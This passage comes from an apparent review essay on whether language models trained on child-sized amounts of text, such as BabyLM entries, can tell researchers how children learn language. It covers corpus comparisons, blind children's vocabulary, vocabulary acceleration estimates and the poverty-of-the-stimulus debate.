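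Padovani and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise more of a repetitive corpus and so has less need to learn general rules. In line with this, models whose answers depended more on word frequency tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.34, p = 0.10). Sentence length may matter too. English sentences average 25 words in Wikipedia and six in CHILDES, so Wikipedia probably has many more in which several words separate a subject from its verb.

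Tests that cover more of grammar than agreement have come out differently. Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, trained models on English and French, with 2.5 million tokens of child-directed speech. Models that learned only one language did better on grammar judgments with child-directed speech than with Wikipedia, but Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning. They found the same pattern with BabyBERTa, RoBERTa and LTG-BERT.

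### Finishing sentences and learning verbs

Minimal pairs test whether a model can recognise a good sentence, but not whether it can produce one. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, tested both. They trained the same kind of model on five corpora of 10 million words and had each model finish 100 openings, such as "I like to play with my". Half the openings were common in children's own speech and half in educational web pages. They excluded openings that were frequent in the training text so that the models couldn't repeat a familiar sentence. A separate language model then judged whether each completed sentence was acceptable.

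| Training text | Acceptable endings, children's openings | Acceptable endings, web openings | BLiMP | Zorro | MultiBLiMP (agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 92.8 | 44.1 | 63.7 | 73.8 | 58.6 |
| TinyDialogues | 91.4 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 68.8 | 57.4 |
| BabyLM mixture | 80.9 | 37.5 | 67.4 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Educational web pages | 44.1 | 21.1 | 68.0 | 76.6 | 91.0 |
| Web sentences of up to six words | 59.9 | 38.2 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 52.9 |

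The rankings almost reverse between the two kinds of test. The model trained on educational web pages did best on BLiMP and agreement but produced the fewest acceptable endings, even for openings from web pages. After a tenth of its training, the CHILDES model completed the example with "toys", while the web model wrote "be a few of the world".

Short sentences explain only part of this, because training on short web sentences raised the score on children's openings from 44.1 to 59.9, still far below the score for CHILDES. The test may also favour simple text, because a one-word ending has less room for error than a long one and the judging model didn't rate whether an ending was interesting or useful. But a short correct sentence is enough for a child who wants a toy, and researchers who think children learn language by using it expect such sentences to come first.

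Child-directed speech might also help models learn the meanings of verbs, which are hard to learn because they describe relationships rather than objects. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 10 million tokens each of child-directed speech, conversations between adults, Wikipedia, and written text from the British National Corpus. They tested whether each model preferred a sentence such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" to the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". They also trained models on text with the words of each sentence shuffled, to find out how much learning verbs depends on word order.

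The CHILDES model scored 92.9 percent with normal text and 13 points lower with shuffled text. The drop was about the same for adult conversation and 1.2 to 3.2 points larger for the written corpora. Training on conversation therefore seems to make models rely less on word order, whether or not a child takes part.

### One family's speech at a time

CHILDES combines recordings from many studies, so a model trained on it learns from more families than any child does. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead trained models on transcripts from individual families. The transcripts came from BabyView, about 1,500 hours of video recorded from the point of view of young children, mostly aged six months to three years. Software transcribed the speech and identified the speakers.

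The researchers selected 20 families who spoke only English. Together the transcripts contained 2.84 million tokens, including the children's own speech, but individual families contributed from 1,170 to 725,600. The researchers trained each model five times and kept only test items whose words all appeared somewhere in the 20 families' transcripts. The table gives results for the larger version of each model.

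| Training text | Tokens | Zorro, GPT-2 | Zorro, GPT-BERT | EWoK, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 50.2 |
| The largest family | 726,000 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 50.1 |
| Sample from all 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 50.3 |
| Everything from all 20 families | 2,842,000 | 67.1 | 67.0 | 50.1 |

The largest family and the sample from all 20 provide nearly the same amount of text, and mixing the families made no clear difference. Using all the text, almost four times as much as the sample, raised the grammar score by 10.5 points for GPT-2 and 7.1 for GPT-BERT. Scores on EWoK, which tests world knowledge, stayed at chance.

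Feng and colleagues report substantial differences between families with similar amounts of text. GPT-2 also scored higher on grammar after training on one family's 101,000 tokens (58.7) than on another's 570,000 (56.0). But repeated runs on the same family typically differed by 2 or 3 points, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the families. GPT-BERT scored 61.8 after training on 3,457 tokens and 59.1 after training on the largest family's 725,600, although the smaller set, a few pages of conversation, is unlikely to have taught it more grammar.

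To explain the differences, Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of the transcripts, such as how varied the word sequences were and how often speakers took turns. The features most closely associated with good scores included the amount and variety of speech. But with only 25 sets of training text, many features could appear important by chance. In 8 of 12 combinations of model and test, a linear regression using these features predicted new results worse than guessing the average.

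The models' predictions were also no better than word frequency at explaining when the children learned words. A word that a family uses often is easier for both a child and a model to learn, so a correlation between what they learn doesn't show that they learn in the same way.

Scores on the tests of meaning and world knowledge improved more steeply with additional text from TinyDialogues than from BabyView. But the TinyDialogues corpora ranged from 10 million to 200 million tokens, while the whole BabyView corpus had fewer than 3 million. The corpora therefore differed in size as well as in kind of text, and the models may have needed more text than BabyView contains before these scores could rise.

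These are all small amounts compared with what a child hears. At the Denver average of about 12,700 words a day, a child would hear 2.84 million words in a little over seven months. The largest family's transcripts contain about eight weeks of speech at that rate, and the average family's contain 11 days. Chance-level scores on world knowledge after so little text are weak evidence about what a model could learn from a whole childhood of conversation.

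### Matching a corpus by size alone

A budget of 100 million words would hold 16 million CHILDES sentences or 4 million Wikipedia sentences, based on the average sentence lengths in Padovani and colleagues' English corpora. Feng, Goodman and Frank found that Wikipedia had nearly nine times as many distinct words as CHILDES in text with the same total number of words.

These differences can affect scores more than a large change in corpus size. Among the 10-million-word corpora that Bunzeck and Zarrieß compared, agreement scores ranged from 53 to 91. GPT-BERT gained only 5 points on BLiMP when its training text grew from 10 million to 100 million words. The models and tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that any two 10-million-word corpora are equivalent.

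Even a corpus made up entirely of speech to children doesn't correspond to a single age. An average Denver child has heard 10 million words from nearby adults by shortly after age two. If 30 percent of those words are addressed to the child, hearing 10 million child-directed words takes about seven years.

If a model learns a rule from 100 million words of mixed text, that much text can be enough to learn it. The speech around a child might still not be enough, because the model may have learned the rule from written sentences that a preschooler rarely hears. Researchers can test this by training the same model on conversation alone, but CHILDES doesn't yet have 100 million words of English.

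## Whether equal word counts are equal evidence

Giving a model no more words than a child hears removes one large difference between them. Warstadt and colleagues argue that results from experiments on models are more likely to apply to people when fewer differences remain. But a child and a model with the same 10 million words still differ in other ways, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

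In 2023 Frank listed three possible reasons why children need so little language: evolution prepared their brains, they perceive the world while they hear words, and they take part in conversations. All three could be true. Children also hear speech while models are given text, a difference that mostly favours the model.

### Counting what a child sees

A toddler who hears "cup" may be holding one, while a text model meets the word only among other words. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has tried to put a number on this advantage. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records one version of the calculation:

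- child by age four: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second = 1,150 trillion bytes
- language model: 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 trillion bytes

By this calculation, the child receives more than 50 times as much data as the model. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a smaller estimate for the child, in which a four-year-old's visual input and all the text on the internet each come to about 100 trillion bytes. The first calculation would also give about 100 trillion bytes for the child if each nerve fibre carried 1 byte a second instead of 10, so the result depends heavily on that rate.

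Training sets have also grown. At 0.78 words per token and 5 bytes per word, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens come to about 130 trillion bytes. The child still receives nine times as many bytes at the higher rate, but slightly fewer at the lower one.

On either estimate, a child takes in far more visual data than language. An average Denver child has heard about 18 million words by age four. As text, those words would take up 92 million bytes, about a millionth of the lower visual estimate. If every byte were equally useful for learning language, matching a model's word count to a child's would hardly matter.

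But most of what a child sees has nothing to do with what anyone is saying, and one moment looks much like the next. LeCun's argument is mainly about learning how the physical world works, and he considers this repetition useful for that. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he also explains why video is much harder for models to learn from than text. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and many details of that frame are impossible to predict. LeCun's solution is a model that ignores those details and predicts a simplified representation of the scene. The number of bytes a learner receives is a poor measure of how much it can learn from them if it has to ignore most of them.

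BabyLM's image-text entries have not shown much benefit from pictures either, although captioned photographs are a thin substitute for what a child sees.

### Children who can't see

Blind children offer a more direct test because they receive almost none of this visual data. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) reports that, as adults, they do about as well as sighted people on many language tasks and process language faster on some.

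Campbell and her co-authors asked the parents of 40 young children who were blind from birth and had no other diagnosis to mark the words their child said on a standard list. They compared each child's vocabulary with norms from 6,574 sighted children. For example, a blind 30-month-old who says 300 words has the vocabulary of a typical sighted 25-month-old, so the delay is five months.

Blind children's vocabularies were on average 7.2 months behind those of sighted children, but individual children ranged from 11 months ahead to 44.5 months behind. Delays were larger among older children. But blind and sighted children with vocabularies of the same size said very similar kinds of words.

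The delay doesn't seem to come from hearing less speech. Campbell, Righter and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children*, compared daylong LENA recordings of 15 blind children with recordings of 15 sighted children of similar ages and backgrounds. The blind children heard an average of 2,124 adult words an hour, and the sighted children heard 2,117. (These figures come from the paper's summary table, but its graphs show rates half as high, which would put both groups almost exactly at the Denver average.) In both groups, about 56 percent of utterances were addressed to a child. Blind children heard slightly more about past, future and imagined events. But with only 15 children in each group, the study could rule out only large differences.

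At the Denver average, a child hears about 2.8 million words in 7.2 months. This is a lot for a toddler but very little compared with the trillions of words that models are trained on. If sight were the main reason children need so little language, blindness should delay them by much more than 7.2 months.

Blind children learn words for things they can't perceive. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, matched 36 blind children with 72 sighted children with vocabularies of the same size. The blind children said some highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", but fewer than the sighted children did. Blind adults make much the same associations with colours as sighted adults, such as red with heat, and researchers can predict these associations from the contexts in which people use colour words.

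Some of what sighted people learn by seeing is therefore also available in language. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue more broadly that language contains abstractions people have developed over many generations, so a powerful enough learner can build a compressed model of the world from language alone.

Unlike text models, blind children still touch and taste things, hear where sounds come from and move around. Blindness makes it harder to use social cues, such as where a parent is looking, so the loss of visual data may not explain the whole delay. Children can therefore learn language without sight, but this evidence doesn't show that they could learn it from words alone.

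### Taking part in conversation

Children influence what they hear next. A toddler who points at a dog may hear its name. Campbell and her co-authors cite research in which 18-month-olds learned a name better when an adult said it just after they pointed. In ordinary pretraining, a model's errors on one passage don't affect which passage comes next.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that a model predicts one unit of text at a time and immediately receives the right answer, so it is corrected far more regularly than any child. Children learn instead from whether other people understand them. The paper suggests that this social feedback could explain part of the data gap.

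Frank thought ChatGPT's success supported the social explanation, because its developers had used people's ratings of its answers to improve how it responds in conversation. But they did this after pretraining the model on an enormous amount of text. The ratings may have taught the model how to use its knowledge of language, but that knowledge still came from the text.

*Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026; published online in 2025) combines several of these explanations in one framework. The framework belongs to constructivism, the view that children gradually build their knowledge of language from what they hear and experience. It has four components, and the paper's keywords include a language-ready brain, a multimodal environment, active learning and dynamic development. As a child's abilities change, she can learn from different things. For example, a baby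 who learns to crawl can reach new toys, which gives her parents new things to name.

The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) summarises the argument as being about how children learn rather than how much information they receive. It says that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, but doesn't show the calculation. At the Denver average, a person would hear about 420 billion words in that time, and would need about a million years to hear as many words as Olmo 3 processed in pretraining.

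Rowland and colleagues offer the framework as a guide for building theories, so they don't estimate how much each component contributes. A model trained on ordinary text has no experience of crawling, pointing or playing, but it is hard to say how many words that experience is worth.

One objection to the social explanation is that some children get little conversation. People talk one-on-one to young Tsimane' children for less than a minute per hour, and Tseltal infants seem to learn some words by overhearing adults. Children may therefore need only a little conversation, or may learn from watching other people talk.

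Adding interaction has not made models much more efficient. BabyLM's best entry with a teacher model barely beat the organisers' baseline, although a teacher that scores stories is very different from a parent answering a toddler.

*Models of human learning should capture the complexity of natural communication* argues that laboratory experiments and brief audio recordings miss much of what happens between children and other people, and calls for much denser recordings of everyday life. Without these recordings, researchers can't easily tell which parts of a conversation help a child most, or build those parts into a model's training.

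### What evolution supplies

A language model starts training with mostly random numbers, whereas a baby's brain has been shaped by evolution. According to Frank, infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, people and events, or the structure of their brains may lead them to acquire it quickly. Either way, they would need less evidence to work out what people are talking about.

Evolution can't have supplied the vocabulary of English, though, because a baby can learn whatever language the people around her speak. It could help a child learn more from each word she hears, but she still has to hear the words.

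Research on innate grammar uses models to find out what a learner can manage without inborn rules, so giving a model the same head start as a child would defeat the purpose. But when a model fails, it may be missing a general ability or some experience unrelated to grammar.

Hearing sounds other than speech may be one such experience. *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models* (2025) cites studies in which models trained on music or environmental sounds matched human behavior better than models trained only on speech. They were closer to people in how they detected patterns in tones and syllables, and in how a native language affected their perception of foreign sounds. Babies also hear music, rain and slamming doors, which word counts don't include.

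Models don't start entirely from scratch either. Developers choose a network's design and settings after seeing how earlier models performed, which is a little like evolution. GPT-BERT, for example, uses several improvements from older systems. The word budget doesn't include the earlier models' training text.

### Finding words in sound

Text gives a model a different kind of advantage, because spaces separate the words and each word's spelling stays the same whoever says it. In speech, words run together and sound different from one person to another.

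*Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models* points out that text and speech are also ambiguous in different places. English spelling distinguishes "sun" from "son", which sound the same, but a speaker's intonation can show whether "Do you want tea or coffee?" is a yes/no question or a choice between two drinks.

Recent models show how much harder it is to learn from sound than from text. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) compared models that generate only speech, only text, or both together. The speech-only models' output had much higher perplexity, meaning that its word sequences were less probable. Letting a model generate text alongside its speech removed much of the difference, even when the model had no prompt and wrote all the text itself.

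However, the speech-only models were nearly as good at reproducing which speech sounds tend to occur together. They had learned a lot about how the language sounds over short stretches but much less about forming plausible sentences.

Some researchers make the problem easier by using phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the first sounds of "bat" and "cat". In *IPA-CHILDES & G2P+*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) converted CHILDES transcripts into phonemes and removed the boundaries between words. They trained models in 11 languages on about 500,000 words each, about as many as an average Denver child hears in 39 days.

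*BabyLM's First Words* (2025) describes how to test whether models like these can find the missing boundaries. A listener who has heard most of "elephant" can easily guess the next sound, but the sound after the end of the word is much harder to guess. A model's predictions should therefore become less certain at the end of a word. The researchers extracted four cues of this general kind from models in 31 languages and used them to divide the text. If the divisions match real words, the model has learned something about words without anyone marking where they begin and end.

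Phonemes still leave out much of the difficulty of real speech, including background noise and differences between voices. Models that learn from raw recordings come closer to a child's task. But *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026), a review of such models, found that none directly implemented a scientific theory of how children begin to learn language.

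Speech also helps learners in ways that text doesn't, because pauses, stress and intonation can show where phrases begin and end. But children have to find words in sound, which a text model never has to do. A model that matches a child on a grammar test after the same number of words has therefore done only part of what the child did.

### Whether each word teaches the same amount

Comparing word counts also means assuming that a word heard at age one provides as much evidence as a word heard at age three. In August 2026, Frank published a test of this assumption using vocabulary records from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months in five datasets.

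His starting point is an accumulation model, which treats every word type as a bucket. Each time a child hears the word, a drop falls into its bucket, and she learns the word when the bucket is full. Some words have bigger buckets because they are harder to learn. Frank's version also lets the drops grow as the child gets older. In simplified form:

- log odds that a child says a word = the child's ability − the word's difficulty
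- ability = the child's basic efficiency + exponent × log(age ÷ 18 months) + a constant

The constant represents 365 waking hours a month, and the model assumes that children hear words at a steady rate. An exponent of 1 means that each word heard counts equally, while an exponent above 1 means that later words count for more.

Suppose a child has a 50 percent chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months, which is odds of 1 to 1. By 22 months she is 10 percent older and, at a steady rate, has heard 10 percent more words. Her odds are multiplied by 1.1 raised to the power of the exponent:

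| Exponent | Odds at 22 months | Chance of saying "spoon" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 10.6 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 13.3 | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |

The last two exponents are the lowest and highest of Frank's five estimates for children. He got them from forms on which parents mark the words their child says. Every child in the study had at least three completed forms, because a single form can't show whether a child with a large vocabulary started well or sped up.

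Frank compared the full model with three simpler ones. The simplest fixed the exponent at 1, and the others allowed acceleration but ignored some of the differences between children. The full model fitted every dataset best. With the exponent fixed at 1, the model had children learning the words on the form between 5 and 254 months of age, or up to about 21 years. With acceleration, the range was 14 to 35 months, much closer to what parents report.

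In another test, he predicted the next form for 371 Norwegian children. When the model had five earlier forms, allowing acceleration improved the prediction for 92 percent of them. But even with five forms, giving each child a separate exponent did not predict better than using a shared one. The evidence for acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much any one child accelerates.

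### The same measurement for language models

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, including the children's own speech. He chose this total to approximate the number of words a three-year-old has heard, although the Denver average for children by that age is about 14 million.

For children, parents record which words a child knows on a vocabulary form. For language models, he took 609 words from that form and fitted curves to the models' surprisal as it fell during training, the method BabyLM's word-learning test uses. The steepness of each curve corresponds to the exponent for children.

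He did this in two ways. He followed models through repeated passes over the full corpus, and he also trained ten new models on each of 18 training sets. The sets ranged from 500,000 to 24 million words, and each contained all the smaller ones, which made this second method closer to a growing child's experience. Neither method showed acceleration.

Because he had originally estimated the children's exponents differently, Frank also applied the models' method to the children's data:

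| Learners | Number | Original estimate | Estimate by the models' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English, Thal | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| American English, Smith | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| American English, Marchman | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 models | – | – | 1.2 |

The second set of estimates is lower partly because it averages many children. If some children learn "spoon" at 18 months and others at 26, the average curve rises more gradually than any one child's. After Frank corrected for this, the estimates ranged from 10.4 to 13.8. Even without the correction, the lowest estimate is more than five times the figure for GPT-2.

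The result seems to extend beyond GPT-2 and child-directed speech. Frank found similarly low values when he reanalysed published results for four kinds of network, including BERT, trained on books and Wikipedia.

He also found that each doubling of a model's training text removed about 20 percent of its remaining avoidable error, however much text it had already been trained on. Halving that error would take nearly nine times as much text. Children's gains, measured in a comparable way, increased with age.

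### Why children might speed up

Frank suggests two main explanations. The first is that children may get more from each sentence as their memory improves and they recognise words faster. The second is that they learn how to learn. For example, a child who knows "cup" and hears someone ask for "the cup and the ladle" can guess that the ladle is the other object on the table.

There is some evidence against relying too heavily on the second explanation. Frank cites earlier simulations by Mitchell and McMurray in which knowing some words made others easier to learn. This changed the timing of vocabulary growth, but the acceleration itself came from differences in how hard the words were. Learning general strategies, such as using grammar to work out meaning, might have a larger effect.

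Simpler speech at the right age is a less likely explanation. Parents don't usually adjust their language closely to a child's level, and training models on easier text first has rarely helped them. Frank does not rule out that richer conversations contribute to the acceleration.

### What the exponent can't show

Frank's exponent measures how vocabulary grows with age, because he had no record of how many words each child had heard. He assumed that children hear words at a steady rate, so that a child who is 10 percent older has heard 10 percent more words. The calculation therefore can't separate the effect of hearing more language from the effect of brain maturation, which has no equivalent when a model is trained on more text.

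Counting from birth could also raise the exponent, since babies say almost nothing for most of their first year. If useful experience began at eight months and every word counted equally after that, a calculation that started at birth would give an exponent of 20 ÷ (20 − 8), or about 1.7, at 20 months. A late start could produce some apparent acceleration, but far too little to explain an exponent above 10.

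Relying on speech production is a more serious problem. Children understand many words before they can say them, as the Tseltal infants did. A toddler whose pronunciation improves may suddenly start saying dozens of words she has known for months, and the form would record this as rapid learning. Frank used production because parents report it more reliably than comprehension and researchers have measured it over a wider age range. He acknowledges that the forms partly reflect general improvements in speaking. A study of comprehension might find a lower exponent.

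A child's first use of a word also differs from a model's ability to predict it. The matched method puts the two on the same scale, but a model may predict "spoon" well without having learned what a spoon is for.

Finally, Frank compared how well different curves fit existing records, without changing what any child heard. The exponent stayed high when he used different groups of words, included children with only two forms, or changed the rules for excluding suspicious records. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one analytical choice, but they can't show what causes the acceleration.

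### What a single total hides

If Frank's model is roughly right, the number of words a child has heard by age three is a poor measure of how much she has had the chance to learn. With an exponent of 11.5, about 88 percent of the evidence a child has accumulated by 36 months comes from the last six months, when she heard only a sixth of the words. The model may exaggerate the change with age, but even an exponent of 2 would put that share at 31 percent.

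A child who hears most of her words at age two or three may therefore learn more than one who hears the same number mostly as a baby. Total word counts can't show whether a model falls behind children from the beginning or keeps up at first and then fails to accelerate. Comparing children and models after each additional million words would show this, provided the tests measured similar abilities.

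It is unclear how long children continue to speed up, because Frank's records stop at 36 months and nobody has yet measured the exponent at later ages. By 36 months, an average Denver child has heard about 14 million of the 56 million words she will hear by age 12.

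## Whether a child-scale benchmark is meaningful

Researchers give three main reasons for testing models trained on child-sized amounts of text. The results could show which rules of grammar children can learn from what they hear, developers can try out training methods cheaply on small corpora, and universities can afford to take part in pretraining research. Only the first reason depends on the word count being close to a real child's.

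### The argument about innate grammar

Linguists call the main argument for innate grammar the poverty of the stimulus. Yang and colleagues set it out in five steps, which in plainer terms are:

1. A child has to find the right rule among several possible ones.
2. What she hears is limited, sometimes misleading, and compatible with more than one of these rules.
3. Children reliably settle on the right rule anyway.
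4. It is hard to see how a learner with only general abilities could do this.
5. Children must therefore have inborn knowledge, specific to language, that leads them to the right rule.

A model that learns the rule challenges step 4. Warstadt and Bowman's version of this reply rests on three premises:

- The model has no built-in knowledge of the rule.
- Its training gives it no help that a child lacks.
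- It learns the rule.

If all three are true, a learner without built-in grammar can acquire the rule from the input a child gets. The rule could still be innate in people, because a child born knowing something useful has a head start over one who has to learn it.

The word budget matters because of the premise about help. The table shows what a result means in the two clearest cases.

| | The model learns the rule | The model fails |
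|---|---|---|
| It had no help that a child lacks | A child's input is enough | Inconclusive, because the child may have had other help |
| It had all the help a child has, or more | Inconclusive, because the extra help may explain the success | A child's input is not enough for this kind of learner |

Giving a model more words than children hear makes its success weaker evidence that it could learn from a child's input, and its failure stronger evidence that it couldn't. Suppose children learn a rule after hearing 20 million words. If a model learns it from 100 million, the other 80 million may have made the difference. If the model fails, a shortage of text can't explain the failure.

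Real models don't fit neatly into either row, since they get punctuation and edited prose but no sights, intonation or conversation. If a model fails after training on more words than a child hears, the failure rules out only one of several explanations. Warstadt and Bowman therefore recommend aiming for the top row and looking for successes, which requires training on no more words than that.

### What the model starts with

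A standard transformer contains no rules of English, but every learner learns some patterns more easily than others. Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge Marco Baroni's criticism that these built-in tendencies are too strong for neural networks to be useful in the debate.

*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the BabyLM organisers' fullest case for child-scale models. It gives two examples from the 2023 contest of methods that may help models learn language. LTG-BERT, the basis of the winning entry, keeps information about a word's position separate from information about its content, which may make roles such as "subject" easier to learn. Contextualizer, which won the Loose track, combined chunks of text from different sources, repeating this 40 times for each chunk. This produced as many training examples as a corpus of 4 billion words and may have helped the model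 recognise which words belong together.

Neither tendency is a rule of grammar. But when one of these models succeeds, it shows only that a learner with its particular tendencies can do so without such rules.

### Counting examples of a rule

Wilcox and colleagues set a stricter condition than a limit on total words. They argue that, at a minimum, a model should be trained on no more examples of the construction in question than a person typically encounters.

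For yes/no questions, the most useful examples have two auxiliaries and correspond to statements in which the main one comes second. "The man who did read the book will leave", for instance, becomes "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that these make up less than 0.1 percent of sentences in speech to children, although their own count is 0.22 percent. A rough calculation, using 0.1 percent and Dupoux's 4.43 words per utterance, is:

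- child aged 4 years 7 months: 21 million words ÷ 4.43 × 0.1% = 4,700 examples
- model: 100 million words ÷ 4.43 × 0.1% = 22,600 examples

The calculation assumes that the sentence type makes up the same share of overheard speech as of speech to children. Even so, it shows that a rare sentence type can still turn up thousands of times in four years. It also shows how many more examples a model's training data can contain than a child hears, even within BabyLM's budget. Edited prose could widen the difference if such sentences are more common in it.

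Yang and colleagues also varied the amount of this direct evidence in the training text. They concluded that neither the amount of text nor the amount of direct evidence is enough to explain how children learn.

Wilcox and colleagues think the largest web corpora probably include linguistics textbooks and articles that discuss the sentences in dispute, so a model could learn from a linguist's example of a rare construction. Researchers can check for such material much more easily in a corpus of 100 million words than in one of several trillion.

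A model trained on text also doesn't have to find words in sound. Wilcox and colleagues think this advantage is too small to undermine results about grammar, but figures from Warstadt and Bowman give some reason for doubt. In 2022 the best models trained on audio scored 58 percent on a spoken version of BLiMP, while RoBERTa models trained on 100 million words of text scored more than 79 percent on the written one. Audio models also have to cope with different voices and background noise, so the difficulty of finding word boundaries may explain only part of the gap.

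### Passing a test without knowing the rule

The remaining premise is that the model has learned the rule. Warstadt and Bowman treat a model's successes as more informative than its failures, but Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue that this depends on trusting the test. If a model can pass without relying on grammar, its success is as inconclusive as a failure.

Very simple models trained on the same child-directed speech as BabyBERTa give a sense of how easy the tests are. One, a 5-gram model, predicts each word from only the four before it. Another does the same with parts of speech, such as noun and verb. At least one of these models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 types of sentence pair and on about a third of BLiMP's 67.

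BabyBERTa still did much better on average, scoring 78.9 percent on Zorro against 63.4 and 57.6 for the simple models. The paper also gives a combined score of 83.4, which counts a pair as correct if either simple model got it right. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because two models with those averages would reach 84.5 if their errors were unrelated, and two random guesses per pair would reach 75.

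The rules that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote by hand, none of which refers to sentence structure, are stronger evidence. For one type of Zorro pair, choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gives the right answer every time. Such rules scored 94.0 percent on Zorro and 84.4 percent on BLiMP. GPT-BERT scored 86.1 percent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words.

A person wrote these rules with the test at hand, whereas a language model learns without seeing it. The rules don't establish that GPT-BERT uses similar shortcuts, but they show that a high score can't rule this out.

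Vázquez Martínez and colleagues prefer a collection of sentences from linguistics publications, with eight plausible examples of each of 519 sentence types. On pairs made from these sentences, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two did about as well as BabyBERTa, once its scores accounted for word frequency. The neural models were also less consistent than people. Human ratings of sentences of the same type varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.45 for the most consistent neural model.

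Wilcox and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the successes are real. One is that nearly all the leading 2023 entries scored above zero on MSGS, meaning that they preferred grammatical rules to superficial ones. But the preference was weak in most of them, and Bazin and colleagues report that most entries in the contest as a whole leaned the other way. (They include the Strict-Small winner among these, although the organisers' table gives it a score of 0.29, on the grammatical side.)

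The organisers also reanalysed the BLiMP results for the constructions that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar. On average, entries did about as well on these as on the rest of BLiMP. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the test sentences for these constructions come from the same kind of template as the others and may allow the same shortcuts. Yang and colleagues cite a stricter test in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text did not learn two of the limits on question words.

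Small models have also done worse so far on other tests that leave less room for shortcuts. Yedetore and colleagues' networks usually ranked yes/no questions formed by the wrong rule highest. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 65 percent on Yang and colleagues' test of four contested rules after training on 10 million words.

### Replies from defenders of innate grammar

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) accept in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* that networks are relevant to the debate. They write that the argument has long had a weakness, which is that it was hard to say which conclusions the evidence available to a child supports. Researchers can use a network to check this, because it shows what a general-purpose learner can learn from a given text.

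The results do not always support their opponents. Earlier researchers had reported that networks learn many of the limits on question words, but Lan and colleagues found that the networks they tested did not handle the exceptions, such as "Which paper did you file without reading?", as people do. Some of those networks had read far more text than any child, so a lack of text is an unlikely explanation.

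Warstadt and Bowman would answer that a network without senses or conversation partners may fail for reasons unrelated to innate grammar. This is a fair point, but it makes their position hard to refute. If every failure can be attributed to what the model lacks, experiments with text-only models can weaken the case for innate grammar but never strengthen it. Warstadt and Bowman accept this imbalance, and say that strong evidence for an innate rule would have to come from a model with no significant disadvantages compared with a person.

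Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the range of explanations by building three helpful tendencies into their models, two specific to language and one general. All three improved the models' grammar overall, but none consistently helped with the four contested rules. These results do not clearly support either side. Models without built-in grammar learn these rules less efficiently than children, but adding something like built-in grammar did not solve the problem. Other innate rules, or a general ability that nobody has tried, might work better.

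Vázquez Martínez and colleagues raise a different objection, about timing. Children learn to add "-ed" for the past tense by about age three, when they know around 300 verbs. A neural model they cite also learned the rule, but from more than 3,000 verbs. A model can therefore learn the right grammar and still be a poor account of how children acquire it. BabyLM entrants save copies of their models during training, which partly addresses this objection because researchers can then check how much text a model had been trained on when it learned a rule.

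Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM's results neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor prove that grammar is innate. They criticise psycholinguists and philosophers who cite the contest as a refutation, and note that its organisers have not claimed this. In 2025 Wilcox and colleagues wrote only that networks can learn "linguistic generalizations" from human-scale text but don't yet do so in a cognitively plausible way.

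Bazin and colleagues are also sceptical of a more ambitious use of these models, simulating how a child's mind works. They argue that if a model learned as a child does, making its text more like a child's input should change its performance, yet they found no consistent effect. Effects on individual tests can still be large. In Bunzeck and Zarrieß's experiments, child-directed speech ranked near the bottom for agreement and near the top for finishing sentences. But realistic text doesn't reliably make models more childlike, so there is little support for the idea that these models learn like children.

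### Predicting how people read

Wilcox and colleagues have another scientific reason for wanting small models, separate from the question of innate grammar. Psychologists use language models to test the theory that a word takes longer to read when it is harder to predict, and this test requires a model whose predictions resemble a person's.

For years, better language models also predicted reading times better, but among more recent models, larger ones do worse than smaller ones. One possible explanation is that very large models are too good at predicting rare words, and so underestimate how long people spend reading them. Large models also memorise long passages, which people seldom do without deliberate effort.

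This is a good reason to keep training small models, but it doesn't justify any particular word budget. The larger models had both more parameters and more text, so the comparison can't show which makes their predictions less like people's.

### Whether small budgets help large models

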